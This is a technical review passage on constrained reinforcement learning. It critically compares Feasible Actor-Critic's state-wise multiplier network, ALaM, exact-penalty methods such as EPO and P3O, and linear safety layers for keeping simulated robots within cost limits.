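The three kinds of network update at different rates. In the Safety Gym tasks, the critics update at every gradient step, the policy at every fourth step and the multiplier at every twelfth. In the speed-limit tasks, the policy updates at every second step and the multiplier at every sixth. In both cases the policy updates three times for each multiplier update, which lets it respond to a penalty before the penalty changes again. Ma and colleagues also hold the multiplier network back until the estimated cost comes close to the limit, so that it does not build up a large penalty during the early violations. They report that these measures make training much more stable, but still list oscillation and sensitivity to multiplier updates among FAC's unsolved problems.

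Their learning rates may contribute to this. Yu and colleagues prove convergence by assuming that the multiplier's step size becomes vanishingly small compared with the policy's. In FAC, the policy's learning rate falls from 0.00003 to 0.000001 over training, and the multiplier's falls from 0.00005 to 0.000005. The policy is updated three times for each multiplier update, so the multiplier's total step is about 0.6 times the policy's at the beginning and 1.7 times at the end. Step sizes in two different networks are not strictly comparable, but these ratios are far from the near-zero ratio that the proof requires.

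### Reading λ(s) as a sign of danger

At an exact solution, λ(s)(V_c(s) − d) = 0 for every constrained state, a condition known as complementary slackness. The multiplier is therefore zero where a state's cost is below the limit, and can be positive only where the cost equals the limit. Where every policy breaks the limit, V_c(s) − d is always positive, so every update raises λ(s) and it grows without bound. Ma and colleagues therefore interpret a multiplier of zero as a cost below the limit, a finite positive multiplier as a cost at the limit, and a multiplier that keeps growing as a sign that no policy can meet the limit. Each of these outputs can also have other causes.

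| λ(s) | How Ma and colleagues read it | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The state is inside the feasible region | A cost critic that underestimates the danger |
| Positive, below a cut-off | The state is on the boundary of the feasible region | A policy that spends its full cost allowance although a safer policy exists |
| Above the cut-off | No policy meets the limit from this state | A policy that has not yet learned to be safe there, or a large reward for taking risks |

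A positive multiplier marks the boundary of the region that the current policy keeps within the limit, which may be much smaller than the region that some policy could keep within it. For example, the robot with the short and long routes does best by taking each route half the time, which gives a cost of exactly 10 and a multiplier of 0.3. But the long route has zero cost, so a policy that always took it would stay well within the limit from the same state.

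A trained network never outputs an infinite multiplier, so Ma and colleagues call a state infeasible when its multiplier exceeds a cut-off, which is 2 in the Safety Gym tasks. At an optimum, the gradient of the reward value balances the gradients of the cost values weighted by their multipliers. If only one state mattered, its multiplier would equal the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the cost gradient. Ma and colleagues therefore average the size of each gradient and use the ratio of the averages as the cut-off, because they expect a finite multiplier to be roughly that large.

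The paper calls the cut-off a heuristic, and it can mislabel both feasible and infeasible states. The gradients balance only when summed over all states, so the ratio of averages gives a typical multiplier, and some feasible states need a larger one. If the robot's short route earned 64 instead of 10, the right multiplier would be (64 − 4)/20 = 3. The cut-off would label the state infeasible even though the long route is still free of cost.

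Conversely, an infeasible state's multiplier can stay below 2 for a long time. Suppose the cost limit is 10, and the lowest possible cost is 10.1 from one state and 30 from another. With separate multipliers and the safest policy already in place, λ rises 200 times more slowly at the first state, because its cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 instead of 20. The right cut-off also depends on the units of reward. Doubling all rewards doubles every finite multiplier but does not speed up the growth at infeasible states, since the multiplier's update uses cost, not reward. A cut-off that works in one task may therefore not work in another.

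Ma and colleagues illustrate this interpretation of the multiplier with one episode from each Safety Gym task. In Point-Button, the multiplier is above 2 when the robot faces moving blocks, and the robot turns and waits. When the blocks move away, the multiplier drops to a finite value while the robot steers around static obstacles, then reaches zero when the path to its destination is clear. In Car-Goal, the multiplier is finite while the car goes around the obstacles and zero when the way ahead is open.

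The behaviour is sensible, but the label "infeasible" at the start of the Point-Button episode is doubtful. An agent can recover from an infeasible state only by exceeding the cost limit, which here would take at least eleven unsafe steps. If the robot waited without touching anything and then drove on at little cost, it followed a policy that met the limit, so the state was feasible. Two episodes are also too few to show how often the labels are right.

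Feasible Actor-Critic argues that the multiplier is needed because a cost estimate above the limit shows that the current policy is unsafe, but not whether a better policy could fix the problem. This is true, but the multiplier network learns from the same cost critic. If the critic persistently overestimates the cost of a state, λ(s) rises there just as it would in a state of real danger.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reading more directly in 2026. They retrained FAC under the name SAC-LagNet and plotted its multiplier over the agent's position at several speeds. In a task with a goal and obstacles, the network separated safe from dangerous positions poorly, and at high speed it gave a high multiplier almost everywhere. In a task where the agent circles inside a boundary, the multiplier did not track how danger shifts with the direction of travel. Their own method, which changes how the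 multiplier network learns, produced maps that tracked both speed and direction. They were promoting that method, and they used a limit of 0.1, a hundredth of FAC's, which makes many more states hard or impossible to keep safe. Even so, the maps are strong evidence that a multiplier network trained in FAC's way can give high multipliers to safe states.

### Can a stricter constraint earn more reward?

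Ma and colleagues also prove the familiar result that, when every starting state is feasible, every statewise-safe policy is also safe on average (Theorem 8). The best reward under the statewise constraint therefore cannot be higher than under the average-cost constraint.

"Feasible Actor-Critic" claims in Theorem 9 of its May 2021 version that the best reward under the statewise constraint is at least as high as the best reward under the average-cost constraint. The theorem assumes that the reward value is concave and the cost value convex in state and policy, and that from every state some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. This last assumption makes every starting state feasible, so Theorem 8, which gives the reverse inequality, also applies. Both theorems can hold only if the two best rewards are equal.

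The reason they give for the claim is that separate multipliers are more flexible than a single one. They are, but the flexibility works in the opposite direction. A network that outputs the same λ for every state gives

E[V(s) − λ(V_c(s) − d)] = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

which is the Lagrangian of the average-cost problem. One multiplier for the whole policy is thus a special case of λ(s). The dual problem looks for the multipliers that make the best penalised value as low as possible, and a wider choice of multipliers can only lower that minimum. Without a duality gap, the minimum equals the best constrained reward. The best statewise reward is therefore at most the best average-cost reward.

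Suppose the robot starts in place A or place B with equal probability, and the cost limit is 10. From A it can take a short route with reward 10 and cost 20, or a long route with reward 4 and cost 0. From B there is one route, with reward 5 and cost 0. Under the average limit, the robot can always take the short route from A, because its average cost is then 10. Its average reward is 7.5. Under the statewise limit, it can take the short route from A only half the time. Its expected reward from A is then 7, and its average reward over both starting places is 6.

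Calculating with multipliers gives the same figures. With λ = 0.3 at both A and B, the best penalised value is 7.5, and no other shared multiplier brings it lower. Keeping λ = 0.3 at A and setting it to zero at B lowers the value to 6. The difference of 1.5 is the reward that the robot could earn by offsetting its bad record at A with its perfect record at B.

The theorem fails even with the concavity assumption. In a one-step counterexample, the state s is uniform between −1 and 1, the action a lies between −3 and 3, the reward is −(a − 2s)², the cost is a + 3 and the limit is 3. The reward is concave in state and action together, the cost is linear, and every state has an action with cost below 3. Under the average limit, the agent can choose a = 2s everywhere, for a reward of 0. Under the statewise limit, a cannot be positive, so the best action is a = 0 whenever s is positive, and the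 agent's average reward falls to −2/3.

The error in the proof is in Lemma 10. Minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a convex function of the other, but Ma and colleagues state that it leaves a concave one. For example, minimising x² + y² over y leaves x², which is convex. The proof then applies Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function to its value at the average state, but the inequality is reversed when the function is convex.

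The mistake does not affect the claim that FAC is safer, but it changes the explanation for any result in which FAC gets more reward than an average-cost method under the same limit. The statewise constraint cannot be the cause, so the advantage must come from another part of the algorithm or from a baseline that did not reach its own optimum.

### Robots with a speed limit

In the first set of experiments, Ma and colleagues trained three simulated robots to move forward while keeping their speed below 1.5, and compared FAC with CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. The table gives averages over five random seeds at the end of training.

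| Robot | Measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 1,318 | 1,303 | 967 | 1,180 |
| | Speed | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| Walker2d | Return | 1,651 | 979 | 1,483 | 460 |
| | Speed | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Ant | Return | 2,121 | 1,898 | 2,017 | 1,646 |
| | Speed | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.43 |

On all three robots, FAC has the highest return and keeps the average speed under the limit. CPO also stays under the limit on all three, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeds it on two and PPO-Lagrangian on one.

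Some of the differences in return are small compared with the variation between seeds. On HalfCheetah, FAC leads CPO by 15 points, but CPO's standard deviation is 120. On Walker2d, FAC leads TRPO-Lagrangian by 168 points, but both methods have standard deviations above 300. The clearest result is against CPO on Walker2d, where FAC's return was about two-thirds higher at a similar speed.

These experiments provide little evidence about safety in individual states, because average speed can be within the limit even if some moments are too fast, just as average cost can be low even if some states are dangerous. Ma and colleagues write that FAC keeps the mean and most of the error bar within the limit. At the last iteration, one standard deviation above FAC's mean speed is 1.47 on HalfCheetah but 1.53 on both Walker2d and Ant, slightly over the limit.

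### Dangerous episodes in Safety Gym

The second set of experiments is a better test of the statewise constraint. A point robot in Point-Button and a car in Car-Goal earn reward by reaching targets in an arena with obstacles, some of which move. The limit is 10% unsafe steps, or a discounted future cost of 10. After training, each method was tested on 100 episodes, and an episode was counted as dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were unsafe.

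| Task | Measure | FAC | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Return | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| | Unsafe steps (%) | 6.4 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Return | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| | Unsafe steps (%) | 6.1 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |

FAC makes dangerous episodes far less common, but it also loses much of the return in Car-Goal, where its return was 32% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, 40% lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's and 60% lower than CPO's. In Point-Button, its return was 9% lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's, 17% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's and 33% lower than CPO's. Ma and colleagues consider this loss reasonable.

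An episode can include collisions without being labeled "dangerous". Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and a full-length one with 100 unsafe steps still passes. FAC's policies were unsafe in just over 6% of steps, or more than 60 steps in a full episode. The experiment therefore shows that FAC complies much better with a loose limit, but not that it can prevent collisions.

The count of dangerous episodes also favours any method that stays well below 10% on average. A method that works perfectly and holds its average at exactly 10% will still exceed 10% in about half its episodes if they are spread evenly around the mean. Three of the four Lagrangian results are above 10%, although Ma and colleagues describe these baselines as meeting their average constraint. The exception is PPO-Lagrangian in Car-Goal, with 9.8% unsafe steps and 47 dangerous episodes. FAC's 3 and 8 dangerous episodes could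 come from a narrower spread between episodes, which a statewise constraint should produce, or from a lower average. Training TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of about 6% would have distinguished the two explanations.

Ma and colleagues found further evidence for the narrower spread when they plotted the estimated future cost of a batch of states during training in Point-Button. With FAC, most states fell below the limit of 10. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the distribution was roughly symmetrical and peaked near 10, so about half the states were above the limit. These are the cost critics' estimates, not measured costs, but they show that the statewise penalty had its intended effect on the estimates it acts on.

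### Off-policy FAC, on-policy baselines

FAC differs from its baselines in both its learning algorithm and its penalty. It builds on SAC, which is off-policy, while CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian are on-policy. Ma and colleagues did not include the natural control, SAC with a single multiplier, so the experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences. The high returns on the speed-limited robots may be due mainly to SAC, especially since a statewise limit cannot raise the best achievable reward.

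Five years later, Zhang and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They trained SAC with a single multiplier and SAC with FAC's multiplier network on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and four million steps each. They also tested two on-policy methods, P3O and CRPO, which had difficulty keeping cost down even in the simplest navigation tasks. Ma and colleagues used different baselines, but these poor results make it more likely that part of FAC's original safety advantage came from SAC.

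The multiplier network seems to account for another part. In the harder button-pressing tasks, SAC with a single multiplier violated the constraint severely, while SAC with the multiplier network was too cautious and earned a lower return. Ma and colleagues' Safety Gym results show the same trade-off between reward and safety, but Zhang and colleagues held the learning algorithm fixed. They report their results mainly as learning curves and normalised averages, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both versions also oscillated strongly during training, and in the two tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, these oscillations lowered the final policy's return in the version with the multiplier network.

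## Stabilising or replacing the multiplier network

FAC's multiplier network lets it penalise each state separately but also makes training unstable. To stabilise training, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), published by Jiaming Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, keeps the network but changes how it learns. Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO), which Linrui Zhang and colleagues introduced with SafeRL-Kit in 2022, instead drops the network and gives violations the same fixed weight in every state.

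### Why a network is harder to control than one number

A single multiplier overshoots because the policy takes time to respond to it. A multiplier network has the same lag, and a violation at one state can also change the multiplier at others. Exact dual ascent would change the multiplier λ at each state in proportion to the violation at that state alone, but FAC updates the network's weights, each of which affects λ at many states.

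A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let λ(x) = b + mx, where x = 0 is a safe state and x = 1 is a dangerous one. The multiplier starts at 1 in both states. The cost is 0.1 below the limit in the safe state and 1 above it in the dangerous one, and the learning rate is 1.

| | Multiplier at the safe place | Multiplier at the dangerous place |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
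| After exact dual ascent | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| After a gradient step on b and m | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The gradient step nearly doubles the multiplier at the safe state, when it should have lowered it. It also raises the other multiplier by 1.9 instead of 1, because both weights contribute to it. In a deep network, this distortion varies across states and as the weights change, so no single learning rate corrects it.

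Training can also erase what a multiplier network has learned about states that no longer appear in the training batches. Suppose the multipliers have the right values, 0.9 at the safe place and 2 at the dangerous one, and the policy now avoids the dangerous place so well that batches contain only the safe one. Each step lowers b by 0.1, which lowers λ at both places. After nine steps the multiplier at the dangerous place is 1.1, although the place is as dangerous as before. The policy may then return there, and the cycle starts again. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and argue that methods for steadying a single multiplier, such as PID control, do not address it.

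### ALaM's quadratic penalty and regression target

ALaM measures the danger of a state s by a feasibility function F(s), which is zero or less exactly when the policy never breaks the safety constraint from s onwards. In the experiments F is the discounted future cost. For each state, the policy's loss contains the usual reward term plus

λ · max{−λ/ρ, F} + (ρ/2) · max{−λ/ρ, F}²,

where ρ is a positive penalty factor. The expression looks awkward because the constraint is an inequality, and the max switches the penalty off when F is far enough below zero. Its slope with respect to F is simpler:

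max{λ + ρF, 0}.

The policy's gradient weights cost by λ + ρF, where F is the constraint violation. With λ = 1 and ρ = 5, a violation of 0.4 raises the weight from 1 to 3 before the multiplier network changes. The term ρF acts like the proportional term in PID control of a single multiplier.

The same expression, λ_target = max{λ + ρF, 0}, gives the multiplier's next value, with F measured after the policy has adapted. A small example, minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, shows how the two parts work together. The best allowed point is x = 1, where the objective still falls by 2 per unit of x, so the right multiplier is 2. In each round below, the learner finds the best x for the current λ, then adds 5 times the violation x − 1 to λ, keeping λ at zero or above.

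| Round | x, plain dual ascent | New λ | x, with quadratic penalty (ρ = 5) | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 5 | 1.02 | 1.95 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.99 |

Plain dual ascent cycles forever at this step size, though it would converge with a step below 4. The quadratic penalty stops x from running far past the limit, so the same large step works. ALaM still needs a multiplier, because in round 1, where λ = 0, the penalty alone leaves x at 1.29, and a larger ρ would shrink the error without removing it. *CSPO* notes more generally that smooth penalties usually match the constrained problem only as their coefficient goes to infinity.

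ALaM trains the multiplier network towards its target by supervised regression. It minimises the squared difference between λ(s) and λ_target(s) over a batch, holding the target fixed when computing the gradient. In the two-weight example, regression run to convergence gives exactly the dual-ascent targets, 0.9 and 2.

The practical algorithm only approximates this. It updates the multiplier network once every 200 policy steps, taking five small gradient steps each time. Wherever the target is above zero, the gradient of the squared error is −2ρF∇λ, so the first gradient step points in the same direction as ordinary gradient ascent on the weights. Regression differs from gradient ascent only if the target stays fixed during the later steps. The published loss function computes the target from the current network but does not specify clearly whether the target is fixed for all five steps.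 Regression also fits the target only at sampled states, so it does not prevent forgetting by itself. ALaM's buffer helps by holding the latest two million steps, half of a full training run.

The last component is the schedule for ρ. After each multiplier update, the algorithm computes the root-mean-square of max{F, −λ/ρ} over the batch and, if the result exceeds 1/ρ, multiplies ρ by 1.01, up to a maximum of 5. Raising ρ is meant to shrink the violation, which equals the last change in λ divided by ρ where a constraint is active. The growth is slow, since going from 1 to the maximum would take 162 increases, or at least 32,400 policy steps.

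### What the convergence proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM's multipliers converge weakly to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that any weak limit point of the sequence of policies is optimal for the constrained problem. Weak convergence means that averages of λ over any fixed region of states converge, but λ need not converge at each individual state, as someone using the network to map dangerous states would want.

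The proof requires the expected reward J to be concave in the policy and F to be convex in the policy at every state. J and F must also be bounded and continuous. Every round must find the best policy exactly, and the multiplier network must fit its target perfectly.

Convexity is the least realistic of these assumptions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right. If F were convex, a policy that averaged the two steering commands would also have to be safe, but it drives straight into the obstacle. The paper tests ALaM on navigation tasks of this kind, among others, so the theorem explains why the update rule is sensible but does not guarantee the experimental results.

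### A target that cannot fall

The theory uses the constraint F ≤ 0, where F is the discounted future cost. This cost is never negative, so the target λ + ρF can never fall below λ. The target rises where the estimated cost is positive and stays level where it is zero.

In theory this does no harm. If some multiplier is large enough to keep the cost at zero, any larger one also works, so an overshoot does not change the best policy. But the proof needs an optimal multiplier to exist, and sometimes none does. In the small problem above, none exists if the violation x − 1 is replaced with a cost of (x − 1)² for x above 1 and zero otherwise. The cost then rises so slowly just above the limit that every finite multiplier leaves x slightly above 1, and λ grows without bound. A collision risk that increases smoothly as a car drives closer to a wall would have the same effect.

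The problem is also practical with a learned critic, because a single overestimate at a state would permanently raise the penalty there, except for any part of the increase that the network forgot.

The experiments avoid this by relaxing the constraint to F ≤ 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a way to prevent overly conservative policies. The update then uses F − 0.1 instead of F, so the target can fall, but only slowly. Since F is at least zero, each update lowers the target by at most 0.1ρ, or 0.5 when ρ = 5. If the agent is already in an unsafe state, F is at least 1, so the target rises by at least 4.5 for the same ρ, and undoing that rise takes at least nine updates.

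### ALaM on Safety-Gymnasium

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM in the same Safety-Gymnasium experiments in which they compared FAC's multiplier network with a single multiplier. The agents range from a point robot and a car to a simulated swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant. They navigate to goals, press buttons, circle within a boundary or run under a speed limit. ALaM builds on SAC, as do most of the other baselines, including a PID version and ASAC, which adapts an earlier augmented Lagrangian method.

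ASAC and the PID version reduced the oscillations of plain dual ascent but often lowered return. In the Button tasks, the PID version was too conservative, as was SAC-FPI, which updates the policy differently in different regions of the state space. Averaged over all eight tasks, ALaM had the best combination of return and cost and the narrowest confidence intervals. In a closer comparison on PointCircle2 and SwimmerVelocity, it trained much more steadily than FAC's multiplier network and violated the constraint less often during training.

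The size of these gains is hard to judge from learning curves and normalised averages. The normalisation rescales each task's results between a minimum and a maximum, so a good score shows that ALaM did well relative to the other methods, but not that its cost was close to zero.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the regression step by keeping the quadratic penalty but training the multiplier network by ordinary gradient ascent. Training oscillated more, and both return and safety got worse. This supports the regression step, although the comparison would be stronger with details of how the two step sizes were matched. No variant keeps regression but removes the quadratic penalty, so the penalty's contribution is less certain.

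The paper also describes ALaM's multipliers as well calibrated, citing heatmaps from two tasks. In the Circle task, the map is symmetrical when the agent is stationary. When the agent moves east, high values shift to the lower right, where its momentum and the anticlockwise route would carry it over the boundary. In the Goal task, the values around obstacles rise with speed, as they should if a faster agent needs more room to brake, while the values inside obstacles fall because a faster agent leaves sooner.

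That last pattern suggests that, inside obstacles, the map shows how quickly λ has been growing, which depends on the cost estimate. An agent inside an obstacle has a cost of at least 1 whatever it does, so the state is infeasible under a limit of 0.1 and the ideal multiplier is infinite at every speed. A finite value there can only reflect λ's growth so far. The map is still useful for ranking dangers, but in such states it probably adds little to the cost critic. A proper test of calibration would compare the multipliers with how often the agent broke the constraint from each state.

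### The exact penalty theorem

EPO avoids the problem of learning λ(s) by not learning it. It relies on a theorem about two problems:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0,

minimise f(x) + κ · max{0, g(x)}.

By the theorem, the two problems have the same solutions if κ is at least the optimal Lagrange multiplier. With several constraints, the penalties are summed and κ must be at least the largest multiplier.

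In the example of minimising (x − 2)² with x ≤ 1, the penalised objective above x = 1 is (x − 2)² + κ(x − 1). Its minimum is at x = 2 − κ/2 as long as κ is below 2, so κ = 1 gives x = 1.5, which breaks the limit, and κ = 2 gives x = 1. Raising κ to 5 or 500 still gives x = 1, because the penalty is zero on the allowed side. A quadratic penalty leaves x slightly above 1 however large its weight, because it is almost flat just beyond the limit and a small violation always lowers the penalised objective.

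This also explains why a fixed κ can work where a fixed Lagrange multiplier fails. In the earlier robot example, the short route has reward 10 and cost 20, the long route has reward 4 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 10. With a fixed multiplier above 0.3, the robot always takes the long route, because reducing cost still improves the objective after the limit is met. An exact penalty with κ = 0.5 is zero once the cost is within the limit, so the best policy takes each route half the time, which is the correct solution to the constrained problem.

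However, when κ is exactly 0.3, every policy that takes the short route at least half the time has the same penalised value. Most of those policies break the limit, so the two problems do not have the same solutions. In general, the theorem therefore requires κ to be strictly larger than the multiplier, although equality is enough for (x − 2)².

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Linrui Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof and introduced P3O, an on-policy method for average-cost limits. The proof assumes that the constrained optimum also minimises the Lagrangian. This holds for convex problems under standard conditions, but training a neural network is not a convex problem, so there the theorem is again more a motivation than a guarantee.

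### How EPO trains a policy

EPO uses TD3 with an added cost critic. It trains the policy to minimise

E[−Q(s, π(s)) + κ · max{0, Q_c(s, π(s)) − δ}],

with κ = 5 and δ = 0.1. For a state whose estimated cost is within the limit, the policy's gradient contains only reward. For any other state, it also contains five times the gradient of the cost. There is no multiplier to update, so the objective changes only as the critics learn.

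EPO applies the max at each state before averaging, so its penalty is statewise. In the earlier batch, with cost values of 14 and 3 and a limit of 10, EPO penalises the excess at the first state, and the slack at the second does not offset it. P3O averages before applying the max, so the slack offsets the excess and there is no penalty.

In the P3O paper's tests, P3O kept its average cost close to the limit. On a task in which an Ant robot circles within a safe region, it achieved a reward of 254 at a cost of 46, against a limit of 50. PPO-Lagrangian achieved 190 at a cost of 28, and CPO achieved 214 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 58. These results support using the exact penalty for average-cost constraints, but they don't test EPO's statewise version.

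Like FAC's cut-off for infeasible states, the right κ depends on the scale of the rewards. P3O either rescales its advantage estimates to a standard range, so that one κ can work across tasks, or raises κ step by step up to a cap. EPO uses unscaled critic values. Linrui Zhang and colleagues found that costs could stay high when κ was too small, while all sufficiently large values gave almost identical learning curves. They recommend values above 5 and a grid search. However, *CSPO* warns that an extremely large κ can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious.

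### Where no fixed penalty is large enough

For EPO's statewise problem, κ must be at least as large as λ(s) at every state. At an infeasible state, λ(s) grows without bound, so no finite κ is large enough. The theorem doesn't apply there because the constrained problem has no solution for the penalised problem to reproduce.

In such a state, EPO trades cost against reward at a fixed rate. Suppose a car can no longer avoid hitting an obstacle. Full braking has a reward value of 2 and a cost value of 0.8, while gentle braking has a reward value of 8 and a cost value of 1.8 because the car stays in contact for longer. With κ = 5 and a cost limit of 0.1, the penalised values are −1.5 for full braking and −0.5 for gentle braking, so EPO chooses gentle braking. If a growing multiplier replaced κ, the policy would switch to full braking once the multiplier passed 6.

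In a later paper, Linrui Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed penalty gives only a suboptimal action at critically dangerous states, but they note that it avoids the numerical trouble caused by a multiplier growing towards infinity. To improve these actions, they treat the policy's output as a starting point and correct it before the agent acts.

Even feasible states can need a very large κ. If the cost limit is 0.1, two actions have cost values of 0.09 and 0.11, and the riskier one earns 1 more in reward, the multiplier is 1/0.02 = 50. EPO with κ = 5 would choose the riskier action, though it would exceed the limit by only 0.01. More generally, if the critics are accurate and the policy picks the best action under EPO's objective, the excess cost at a feasible state is at most the extra reward over the best safe action divided by κ. With κ = 5 and an extra reward of 1, the excess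 is at most 0.2, which would bring the cost to three times the limit.

### ALaM or EPO?

Neither paper includes an experiment comparing ALaM with EPO. P3O performs poorly as a baseline in the ALaM paper, but this is weak evidence about EPO, which, unlike P3O, learns off-policy and penalises each state.

EPO is clearly easier to tune. Apart from the cost limit and the settings of TD3, its only setting is κ, and setting κ too high usually does less damage than setting it too low. ALaM adds a network with its own learning rate, an update interval, a number of regression steps, and a growth rate and cap for ρ. These settings were the same for all eight tasks, which suggests they need little adjustment. ALaM's multiplier can also grow to suit the task, whereas κ has to be large enough from the start.

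In principle, ALaM offers more information about risk than EPO. EPO's cost critic estimates how dangerous a state is under the current policy, but EPO has no output that indicates how strongly the constraint conflicts with reward there. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning the motion of autonomous cars, uses such a signal. It learns a multiplier for each state with a version of PPO and treats values above a set threshold as infinite. ALaM's steadier training should make multipliers a more reliable measure of this conflict, but the heatmaps are not enough to establish that.

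Both methods depend on the cost critic, but its errors can affect ALaM for longer. Suppose the critic overestimates a safe state's cost, putting it 0.5 above the limit for 20 multiplier updates. With ρ = 5 and a network that fits its target exactly, ALaM adds 2.5 to the multiplier at each update, or 50 in total. Once the critic correctly estimates a cost of zero, the multiplier falls by 0.5 per update, so it takes 100 updates, or 20,000 policy steps, to return to its old value. EPO would drop the penalty as soon as the estimate fell below the limit.

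ALaM's memory helps when the critic briefly underestimates a danger. If a state's multiplier is 10 and the cost estimate drops to zero, ALaM takes 20 updates to remove the penalty, while EPO removes it immediately. ALaM also guards against underestimates by training two cost critics and using the higher estimate, but this makes overestimates more likely. Neither method penalises a danger that the critic permanently misses.

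## Safety layers: correcting each action

A safety layer checks every action that a policy proposes. It predicts the action's effect and, if that would break a limit, substitutes the nearest action that would not. Multipliers and penalties, by contrast, shape the policy during training but leave the finished policy's actions unchecked. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) designed a safety layer for physical systems such as data-centre cooling, aiming for no violations, even early in training.

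### Predicting the next safety signal

The layer works with a safety signal, a measured quantity such as a temperature that must stay below a limit C. A minimum distance fits the same form with its sign reversed. If c is the signal now and c′ is the signal one step later, the model is

c′ ≈ c + g(s)·a,

where a is the action and g(s) is a vector with one number for each component of the action. A small network computes g from the state s, so the effect of an action can vary freely between states, but within any one state it is a straight line.

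Training g requires only single recorded steps, each containing a state, an action and the next state. Training minimizes the squared difference between c′ and the prediction c + g(s)·a. The steps can come from any mixture of controllers, so industrial logs produced by human operators and old software can be used.

### The nearest allowed action

Let μ be the action that the policy proposes. The layer solves

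minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C.

If μ already satisfies the limit, it is the answer. Otherwise the nearest allowed action lies exactly on the limit. Setting the gradient of the Lagrangian ½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c + g·a − C) to zero gives a = μ − λg, and substituting this into c + g·a = C gives λ. One formula covers both cases:

λ = max{0, (c + g·μ − C)/(g·g)}, a = μ − λg.

This λ is a Lagrange multiplier like those of the earlier methods, but the layer computes it exactly at each step instead of learning it.

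Suppose the policy proposes (0.8, 0.2), g is (0.5, 0), the signal is 0.3 and the limit is 0.5. The predicted signal is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is 0.2 too high. Dividing 0.2 by g·g = 0.25 gives λ = 0.8, so the layer subtracts 0.8 × (0.5, 0) = (0.4, 0) and the agent takes the action (0.4, 0.2). The predicted signal is now 0.5. The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the signal.

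Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network that took both state and action as input. It corrected unsafe actions but needed gradient descent at every step, careful step sizes and a penalty weight for each limit. The linear model replaces this with a few lines of arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues later used repeated gradient corrections again in their Unrolling Safety Layer.

### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

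Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In the one- and three-dimensional Ball tasks, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent fires thrusters to reach a fixed target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ends the episode.

For each task, they gathered 1,000 episodes of random actions and fitted g with a network of just ten hidden units. They set the layer's limits inside the real ones to leave room for inertia. The ball could move between 0 and 1 in each dimension, but the layer's limits were 0.1 and 0.9. The spaceship's margin was 0.05 in a corridor of width 1.

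The policy was trained with DDPG. One baseline was plain DDPG, and the other added a penalty near the boundaries, using the best of six penalty margins for each task. Over ten random seeds per task, the agents with the safety layer never crossed a boundary in the evaluation episodes run after each training episode, while both baselines often did. The safety layer also gave the highest returns and the fastest learning. On the Spaceship tasks, it was the only method that learned a reasonable policy, and the penalty near the walls made returns strongly negative.

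The count of zero violations excludes the random-action episodes used to fit g, which could also end at a boundary. A plant with existing logs could fit g without collecting new data, but a new robot would have to gather that data somehow. Much of the gain in return also comes from the rule that ends an episode the first time the agent touches a boundary. Without the layer, many episodes ended before the agent found the target, so it had little reward to learn from. Neither baseline was a constrained method. Dalal and colleagues ruled out CPO because it limits cost only on average.

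### Errors in the linear model

The correction moves an action only until the predicted signal equals the limit, so if the prediction is too low, the true signal exceeds the limit. If the first component of g in the example were 0.6, the corrected action (0.4, 0.2) would raise the signal to 0.54. A lower limit leaves room for such errors but allows fewer actions. With a limit of 0.45, the layer would set the first component of the action to 0.3, and the true signal would reach only 0.48.

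Because the formula divides by g·g, the correction becomes large when g is small. To remove an excess of 0.2, the layer moves the action by 0.2 divided by the length of g. This distance is 0.4 in the example, but it would be 20 if g had length 0.01. When g is that small, a little noise in the network can turn a small correction into a large one.

The model also has no term for changes that don't depend on the action, so it predicts that a zero action leaves the signal unchanged. This is nearly true of the ball, whose velocity is the action. But a spaceship keeps drifting towards the wall with its engines off, so the margin near the walls has to cover that drift.

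Low prediction error on held-out data does not reliably indicate safety. When Dalal and colleagues repeated a single random action throughout each data-gathering episode, the fit improved but the safety layer got worse. They concluded that varied data mattered more than a close fit. In SafeRL-Kit, Zhang and colleagues trained g alongside the policy because a model fitted beforehand may be wrong about the states that a trained policy visits. They still attribute much of the layer's weakness in their tests to errors in the linear approximation.

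### A cost that gives no warning

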